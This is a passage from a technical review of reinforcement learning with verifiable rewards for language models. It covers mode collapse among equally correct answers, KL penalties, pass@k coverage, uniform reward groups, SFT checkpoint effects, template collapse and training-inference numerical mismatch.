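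Sampling more responses recovered few of the missing solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 512 responses to each of 32 problems per task and level. In the Python task, the responses contained an average of 1.3 to 3.8 distinct solutions per problem, although each problem had more than 200 valid ones. In graph colouring, they contained 1.7 to 2.6. PantryPlan was a partial exception, with 4.9 to 6.9 of about 16 solutions found. Going from 256 to 512 responses still added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions per problem in that task.

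For all 21 pairs of hosted models, combining four responses from each model gave more distinct solutions than the two models averaged with eight responses each. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, is less dependable. It revealed more solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol but somewhat lowered its accuracy. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21% because most responses reached the length limit.

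### The race between equally good answers

Part of the narrowing comes from the way policy gradients update a softmax. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the odds between any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage. If two correct outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains on the other. This is the continuous form of the softmax update worked out earlier, and the feedback is the one Barzdukas and colleagues also proved.

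The theorem assumes that each outcome has its own logit, that steps are infinitely small, and that updates follow the gradient of the expected reward without sampling noise. It doesn't support the stronger claim by Sinha and colleagues that the collapse is exponential, inevitable and independent of entropy regularization. The theorem covers only the expected reward, and an entropy bonus changes that objective. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the logits don't change on average.

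The more likely correct answer also gains on the other more slowly as the policy improves. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a correct answer equals the policy's error rate, which shrinks during training. In the earlier example, two correct answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2. Under these equations, the odds between the correct answers rise from 1.67 to about 3.8 by the time the error rate reaches 1%. They reach 19, a 95/5 split, only when the error rate is about 0.02%. After that, they grow roughly as the square root of training time. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, speeds up these changes but leaves the odds at each error rate the same.

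The average update can start a collapse, but it seems too weak to produce the near-total losses in the ModeBench runs. The network's shared weights could add to the effect, and sampling noise probably contributes too. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument for the role of sampling noise. It begins with an ideal update that maximizes reward minus a penalty on the distance from the current policy. This update multiplies the probability of every response with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratios between correct answers stay fixed. This differs from the result of Sinha and colleagues because the ideal update works directly on probabilities, as the replicator equation does, whereas ordinary training changes logits.

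Real updates use a finite sample, and the sampling errors reduce variety on average. Suppose a policy is fully refit each round to 16 of its own responses, all equally good. Each solution's expected share stays the same because none has an advantage. But the expected PCMD shrinks by a sixteenth per round, roughly halving in 11 rounds, because a solution that goes unsampled disappears for good. Actual updates move the policy much less than a full refit, so variety falls more slowly.

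Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a model trained on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every sample. The expected entropy falls if entropy curves downward along each possible update, which may not be true of a real network. They predicted that a reward of −1 for every sample would also reduce entropy in the long run, and it did in their experiment. In reinforcement learning runs, standard methods for reducing noise in the advantage estimates slowed the fall in entropy, as expected if this explanation is right.

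### What a KL penalty preserves

The other cause of narrowing lies in the objective, and would remain even with a perfect optimizer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximizes

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, using a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

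$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two answers are therefore their odds under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.05 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Gaps of this size are easy to create by accident. A learned reward model may slightly prefer one style, or a length penalty may take 0.1 off the longer of two valid proofs.

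When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the odds between them from the reference policy. If the reference policy favours one answer 95 to 5, so does the optimal policy. Without the penalty, every split between them is optimal, so the training dynamics determine the outcome.

In the title of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the objective. Sinha and colleagues credit the paper with the term "outcome-level mode collapse". The formula predicts narrowing when $\beta$ is small compared with the reward gaps or when the reference policy is already narrow, but not when rewards are exactly equal and the reference is broad.

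Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, give a different reason. They note that maximizing reward plus entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to a reward-weighted target, and that this direction of the divergence is "mode-seeking", meaning it favours one peak of the target over covering them all. But it favours one peak when the model can't represent the whole target. A language model can spread its probability over several answers, so the minimum is the target itself, which includes every equally rewarded answer.

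On ModeBench, a KL penalty behaved much as the formula predicts. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with six values of $\beta$. The starting model already gave varied answers on PantryPlan, with a PCMD of 0.91, and training with $\beta=0.3$ produced a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.825. The same setting left PCMD at only 0.10 and pass@8 at only 0.207 on MathIR, where a different remedy reached a pass@8 of 0.816.

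### Does training add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

A dispute about what RLVR does centres on the pass@k of trained models. Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that training can shrink the set of problems a model solves within $k$ attempts. Many people read this as evidence that training mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has.

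Later experiments support the basic observation. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over four benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on school mathematics with GRPO. In 15 of 18 comparisons, both pass@16 and pass@32 ended below the starting model's.

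This decline reflects a widening gap in solve rates between problems. It is different from mode collapse on a single problem, since pass@k doesn't depend on which correct solution the policy uses. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so that 256 attempts at each almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%.

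Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to interference through shared weights. They sampled solutions from the starting model and found that the probability of the correct ones fell during training. Updates on one problem also increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. Pairs of checkpoints with more interference had larger drops in pass@128. This correlation suggests that their explanation may be right, but both quantities change as training goes on. A policy may also give an old solution less probability because it now solves the problem another way.

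Pass@k at large $k$ is also a questionable measure of ability. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including the correct answer. Some of the starting model's advantage at large $k$ could therefore come from lucky guesses, which a more consistent model makes less often. Average scores can also hide gains on some problems that are offset by losses on others. Showing that training added an ability would require comparing the models problem by problem and checking the reasoning behind the rare successes.

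Several results count against the stronger claim that learning from right-or-wrong rewards must shrink coverage. Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with *evolution strategies*, which randomly change the weights, score each altered model and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. With the same kind of reward and about the same computation, evolution strategies raised average accuracy, pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting model's, though accuracy rose less than with GRPO. The loss of coverage therefore depends at least partly on the algorithm.

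Results also depend on the test. In another comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks and raised it slightly on two. When Huang and colleagues trained for 20 passes on one mathematics dataset without a KL penalty, accuracy rose on similar problems but fell severely on much harder ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite a further explanation from other researchers, who blame reinforcement learning runs that are too short and over-specialization during pretraining. The evidence so far shows that ordinary GRPO often loses coverage, but it doesn't settle whether a different recipe can teach a model something it had no chance of doing before.

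### Keeping more than one solution

**Replaying stored solutions.** The method from d'Aliberti and colleagues saves one correct response for each solution that appears during training, up to 16 per prompt. At every update it takes one prompt's saved solutions in turn and adds a supervised loss that raises their probabilities, weighting each solution equally no matter how often the policy has found it. The table shows the change from adding replay, averaged over the ModeBench tasks.

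| Model | Pass@8, added to Dr. GRPO | PCMD, added to Dr. GRPO | Pass@8, added to MaxRL | PCMD, added to MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

The gains in pass@8 are probably due largely to the sparse signal in these runs. Most groups were entirely correct or entirely wrong, and replay still provides a gradient for such groups. It would help less in a recipe that already filters them out. Weighting the stored solutions equally accounts for some of the extra variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted each solution by how often the policy had found it, the smallest model produced 0.32 fewer extra solutions per prompt in eight samples, with no clear difference in pass@8.

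Replay increased the share of correct training responses by only 1.4 percentage points in a test on 21 programming problems written by people. The method needs no extra rollouts, but it must process the stored solutions at each update. It also needs a checker that can tell solutions apart, and it can't store a solution that the policy never finds.

In **inverse-probability scaling**, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose that in a group of eight, four responses give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and three are wrong. The scaled rewards are 2 for A, 8 for B and 0 for the wrong answers, with a mean of 2. Relative to the mean, B gets +6, A gets 0 and each wrong answer gets −2. In theory, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so equally good answers become equally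 likely.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the method cut the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Sinha and colleagues report that the method also reduced collapse in language-model reasoning and molecule design, while performing at least as well as the baseline.

The scaling needs no second model and adds almost no computation, but it only works if outcomes repeat within a group. When all eight responses count as different outcomes, every reward is multiplied by 8, so the scaling has no effect. It also increases the rewards for rare answers the most, which is dangerous if the checker sometimes accepts a wrong one.

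**Distribution matching.** Li and colleagues add a loss equal to the mean squared difference between two distributions over the responses in a group. The target distribution weights each response in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a temperature. The policy's distribution is based on its average log probability per token. On text versions of hard optimization problems, such as planning short routes, solution quality relative to a near-optimal solver rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, and on versions with images it rose from 38.4% to 43.1%. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%.

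These results measure quality, so they are indirect evidence about variety. The method is easy to apply because it doesn't need to recognize distinct solutions, but that also means it can't balance them. If seven of eight correct responses use one solution, the target gives that solution seven eighths of the weight. The loss also adds two settings to tune.

A conditional KL penalty applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses, so it holds back accuracy less than an ordinary KL penalty does. Huang and colleagues compute how much each correct response has gained in log probability over the reference policy, subtract the average gain of the correct responses in the group, and penalize the remainder. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct responses as an ordinary one with a coefficient of 0.3,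 with consistently higher accuracy. The method requires an extra pass through the reference policy and has no effect on a prompt with fewer than two correct responses in the group. Like any KL penalty, it can't add variety that the reference lacks.

Most mathematics checkers compare only the final number, so replay can store just one solution per problem. In tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, replay still raised Dr. GRPO's pass@32 on all six mathematics benchmarks. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 recovered from 0.767 to 0.850, close to the starting model's 0.875. But MaxRL also reached 0.850 without replay, and adding replay made little difference on the four benchmarks they tested. When the checker can't distinguish solutions, changing the advantage formula is therefore a simpler first experiment than building a store of past answers.

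## Keeping a usable learning signal

Reinforcement learning can favour one response over another only if their rewards differ. GRPO compares rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a prompt that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the reward gradient. A run can waste a large share of its rollouts this way while its loss curve looks normal.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

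When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, each reward's difference from the group mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantage formula gives 0/0, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus still produce gradients for this prompt.

Suppose each response is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a uniform group is

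$$P_{\text{uniform}}=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. When prompts differ in difficulty, applying it to a policy's average accuracy underestimates the share of uniform groups. For example, a policy that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but all its groups are uniform.

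He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the share of uniform groups the *advantage collapse rate*. They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty. With groups of 8, the average rate was between 28% and 45%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every answer was wrong in 24.8% of groups and right in 15.2%.

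They also compared 245 configurations with different model sizes, problem difficulties and group sizes. The rate over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The rate is therefore a useful early warning, but this correlation doesn't show that uniform groups caused the poor results. A small model working on hard problems would have many all-wrong groups and a low final score even if uniform groups did no harm.

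As training succeeds, groups in which every answer is correct become a larger problem than groups in which every answer is wrong. In *DAPO* (2025), the share of prompts that the policy always solved kept rising during the run. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that operate phone apps.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the start but warns against overreacting. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The team was ready to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

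### Why rare successes teach slowly

Uniform groups make the gradient estimate noisier but don't bias it. If GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, its average gradient on a prompt is $(1-1/G)\,\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. This holds for every value of $p$, because the whole average comes from the mixed groups. The more basic problem is that $\nabla_\theta p$ is itself small when the policy almost always fails.

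Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this before GRPO existed. For a prompt $x$ with average reward $V(x)$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\big(\mathrm{std}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\gamma(x)$ is the most that the logits can respond to a small change in the weights. If the policy's responses nearly all earn the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, even when that reward is poor and a much better answer exists. PPO has the same problem. An optimizer that rescales the gradient of the whole batch doesn't solve it, because these prompts still contribute little compared with the others.

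The theory was tested on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two models that are tiny by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

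To test whether poor exploration explained these results, Razin and colleagues also trained small classifiers with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the low-variation inputs, while supervised training reached it quickly. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that as the reward's initial standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks, the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning but no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training.

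Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses didn't help. On NarrativeQA, all nine settings did worse on the training data than the default, which reached a reward of 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. After a shorter round, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward that it reached after the full round.

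GRPO partly compensates for rare correct answers by dividing each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When one response in eight is correct, this raises the correct response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. But the policy still has to sample a correct answer first.

### The best starting checkpoint may not have the best score

A little supervised fine-tuning can give reinforcement learning a usable signal, but a lot can weaken that signal. Chen, Liu and Meng argue in *SED-SFT* that the usual supervised loss concentrates a model on a few response patterns and so limits later exploration.

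In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested how the length of supervised training affects the reinforcement learning that follows. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the data, and trained each checkpoint for 400 steps using GRPO with groups of 8. The table shows averages over three seeds. The two right-hand columns come from a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem instead of 20.

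| Supervised passes | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL (128 samples) | Pass@10 after RL (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

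The checkpoint with the best initial pass@1 ended up worst in both evaluations. It trailed the 1.0-pass checkpoint by 32.5 points during training, but by only 4.4 in the evaluation with more samples, where pass@10 fell for all five checkpoints. Sample size alone shouldn't produce such a difference, because both estimates are unbiased. The ordering is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

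Aphale and Liu explain the failure by uniform groups. They solve $p^G+(1-p)^G=\tfrac12$ for the accuracy below which most groups are uniform. When $p$ is small, the first term is negligible, so

$$p^*(G)\approx1-2^{-1/G}$$

This threshold is 0.083 for groups of 8, 0.042 for groups of 16, and 0.021 for groups of 32. The 5.8-pass checkpoint started with a pass@1 of 0.187, well above the threshold, but in one seed it fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. At 0.020, according to the formula, 85% of groups would be uniform. In the same experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, every checkpoint started above 0.35 and improved slightly.

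A lack of signal could explain why the Qwen run recovered so little, but it can't explain the initial fall. At an accuracy of 0.187, the formula predicts that only 19% of groups are uniform, and an absence of gradients would leave accuracy unchanged. The explanation also depends on the responses being nearly identical, and they weren't. At step 200, pass@10 was 0.176, close to the 0.183 expected from ten independent attempts at 2% accuracy and far above the 0.020 expected from ten identical ones. The 85% figure was also calculated from accuracy on test problems, not by counting uniform groups in training.

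Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token, raised the 5.8-pass checkpoint's initial pass@1 to 0.600. The formula gives a uniform-group rate below 2% at that level, yet pass@10 never exceeded 0.214 during GRPO. A KL penalty also failed to help at the one strength tested.

The proposed screen flags a checkpoint as high risk if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. Aphale and Liu measure this entropy at the first token of the response, which takes one forward pass per prompt. They chose the cutoff using the same runs it is meant to judge. In the seed used for calibration, the screen flagged the 1.9-pass checkpoint, which they recommend, but did not flag the 3.8-pass one, which did poorly. Across the 15 Qwen runs, initial pass@1 was a stronger predictor of the best pass@10 than entropy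 was, with rank correlations of −0.75 and +0.69 respectively.

The study covers two code models, trained with LoRA adapters and tested on 40 problems. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* supports the study's general warning with hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and seven mathematics benchmarks. Some models with better supervised scores ended up substantially worse after GRPO than models with no supervised stage. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at large $k$ predicted the outcome much better than the score before GRPO did. However, pass@k may not separate checkpoints from a single supervised run, since pass@64 ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the Qwen checkpoints. Running GRPO briefly from two or three checkpoints is a more direct test.

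### Reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt

Prompts with little reward variation may also harm training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied models that act over several turns, for example by pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. They describe *template collapse*, in which a policy's reasoning varies between attempts but is much the same for every prompt.

Let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning text. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

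$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Ordinary entropy monitors can give a higher reading to a policy whose reasoning ignores the prompt than to one whose reasoning depends on it. They track $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy of the reasoning $Z$ for a given prompt $X$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and four possible reasoning texts. A policy that picks evenly among all four texts for either prompt has $H(Z\mid X)=1.39$ nats and $I(X;Z)=0$. If it instead picks evenly between two of the texts for one prompt and between the remaining two for the other, both quantities are 0.69 nats.

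Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it within a batch. They compute the likelihood of each reasoning text under every prompt and check how often the text's own prompt gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, a policy that ignores them would score 1.6%. A continuous version takes the text's average log likelihood per token under its own prompt and subtracts the same measure under a mixture of all the prompts. The method needs no second model, but a batch of 8 prompts with 16 responses each requires 1,024 likelihoods. The estimate could also be misleadingly high if the reasoning repeats details from the prompt without using them.

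In the runs without filtering, the estimate fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the estimate's rank correlation with task success reached +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is too weak for judging a single run, but an early fall in the estimate is a good reason to read some of the model's reasoning.

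Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio. As in the theory of Razin and colleagues, the reward gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. The gradient from the KL and entropy terms doesn't shrink with that standard deviation. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. These terms and sampling noise therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts.

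This shows what dominates the update, but not that it makes the reasoning stop depending on the prompt. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose reasoning does depend on the prompt. An entropy bonus or sampling noise is a more likely cause.

An experiment on Sokoban gives more direct evidence that reward variance matters. Wang and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, and the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

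Their remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the filter keeps the first three. The table shows the best success rate (%) of Qwen2.5-3B without and with the filter.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake (navigation) | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (arithmetic) |
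|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from Sokoban, and its size is uncertain because another comparison with the same model and task gave a filtered result of 23.6% rather than 28.9%. Average scores also rose for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The filter needs no extra rollouts, and computing gradients for fewer prompts cut the time per step by 26% to 41%.

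Performance sometimes improved even as the reasoning became less dependent on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but only half of the responses to each, those with the highest and lowest rewards, the success rate in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the estimated mutual information between prompt and reasoning fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

High reward variance can also come from luck. In FrozenLake, slippery ice moves the agent at random, and the filter's advantage disappeared once randomness reached 80%. The filter also helps less when all prompts have similar variance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before using the filter, by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by 5 points, but three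 cases are too few to set a cutoff.

### What each remedy costs

*DAPO* introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. If a share $u$ of groups is discarded, this takes about $1/(1-u)$ times as many rollouts, or 1.8 times at 45% and 6.7 times at 85%. In *DAPO*, adding dynamic sampling after four other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The run also reached a given accuracy sooner, partly because the slowest responses determine how long generation takes, so extra rollouts need not add much time.

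This filter keeps more groups from prompts of middling difficulty. With groups of 8, a prompt at $p=0.5$ produces a mixed group 99% of the time and one at $p=0.05$ only 34% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for this bias, but the filter doesn't cause it, since ordinary GRPO gets no reward gradient from the discarded groups either. The variance filter in *RAGEN-2* does add a bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group with one correct answer in eight has less than half the variance of an evenly split group, so the filter can discard a rare success on a hard prompt.

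Results from dynamic sampling vary. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it required more compute and hindered further gains after accuracy peaked around step 75. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones. This doesn't match the method in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards each prompt's whole group of responses.

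In larger groups, it is less common for every response to get the same reward, but the share of such uniform groups can fall without a matching improvement in training. If each response is correct with probability $p=0.05$, 128 responses contain 6.4 correct answers on average, whether they form 16 groups of 8 or 8 groups of 16. With a fixed budget, larger groups also mean fewer prompts. On Sokoban, Wang and colleagues got 24.2% success from 32 prompts with 4 responses each and 15.6% from 8 prompts with 16 each, both without filtering. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives hard prompts more responses than easy ones. This finds more of the rare successes, but at $p=0.01$ the first one takes 100 attempts on average.

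Partial credit, such as a reward for each test that a program passes, can separate responses that all fail. It also changes the goal, so a policy may learn to collect the easy points. GRPO's normalization makes this worse by amplifying small differences in reward. If seven programs score 0.10 and one scores 0.11, the best gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Omitting the division by the standard deviation keeps the advantage small when the reward differences are small. Length penalties can create the same problem in groups where every response is correct, because only the penalties then separate the responses. *DAPO* avoids this by filtering groups on correctness instead of total reward.

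Other methods change the advantages directly. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts, which would also amplify lucky guesses and checker errors. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called RL-ZVP that gives nonzero advantages to groups whose answers all receive the same reward. These advantages are based on token entropy, so the size of the update depends on the policy's uncertainty.

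He and colleagues add made-up rewards to a uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. If five of the eight groups in a batch are uniform, each gets seven virtual rewards. Every response in an all-wrong group then has an advantage of about −0.77, and every response in an all-right group has +0.77. On average this favours correct answers, because pushing down wrong ones leaves more probability for the rest. But when correct answers are very rare, that average push is tiny compared with the noise. In all-right groups, the method reinforces whatever the policy already does. They compared it with filtering on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

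| Treatment of uniform groups | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Rollout cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (GRPO) | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Drop them | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| Resample until the batch is full | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| Add virtual rewards | 74.1% | 1.0× |

The gain from virtual rewards is large, but the GRPO baseline looks weak. On GSM8K, all six models scored lower after GRPO than before any training, and five of the six also scored lower after training with virtual rewards. For the model in the table, the scores were 86.3% before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% with virtual rewards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reducing a drop in accuracy that better tuning would have prevented.

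Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately helps in choosing a remedy. When most uniform groups are all correct, the training set has become too easy, and replacing solved prompts with harder ones takes less compute than repeatedly sampling and discarding them. When most are all wrong, easier prompts or a short supervised stage are better first steps, because changing how advantages are calculated doesn't supply correct answers that the policy never samples.

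## Matching the sampling software to the training software

The policy gradient is correct when its probabilities come from the same policy that generated the responses. In most training systems this is only approximately true, because the inference engine and the training engine assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This *training-inference mismatch* can make a run fail even when its rewards, data and settings are sound.

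### How identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each calculation, so a long sum depends on the order of addition. In bfloat16, the smallest number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. If you add the two small numbers first, you get 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Graphics processors usually keep a more precise running total and round it at the end, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

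The two engines add in different orders because they run different *kernels*, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. Inference engines use kernels written for fast generation, and some of those don't work in training. A kernel splits a large matrix into tiles, sums each tile and then combines the partial sums. Tile size often depends on how many responses the engine processes at once, so a prompt's probabilities can change slightly with the other prompts in its batch. Some kernels also let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same input can give different results on two runs. Finally, generation handles one new token at a time, while training processes the whole response in parallel.

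Each layer passes its rounding errors to the next, and they end up in the logits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so if the engines round a logit of about 20 to neighbouring values, the odds of that token differ by 13%. The errors can grow much larger in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

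### Measuring the gap

The *log-probability gap* for a sampled token $y_t$ is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where both engines use the weights from the time of sampling. The gap is zero if the engines agree. A gap of 1 means that the training engine gives the token 2.7 times the probability that the inference engine gave it.

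Most gaps are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports some near 1, in training batches whose average gap was small. In one example, Qwen3-8B began a sentence with "The problem states that", but the training engine's most likely token after "states" was a colon and a line break.

The gaps add up over a whole response, so the probability ratio between the engines is $\exp(\sum_t\delta_t)$. If the gaps are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, their sum over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{8000}$, or about 1.8. The ratio is then typically off by a factor of about 6, which grows to about 36 over 32,000 tokens.

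The same disagreement also matters more for unlikely tokens. In their September 2026 study of mismatch, Yu and colleagues write the ratio $k=e^{\delta}$ for one token as

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

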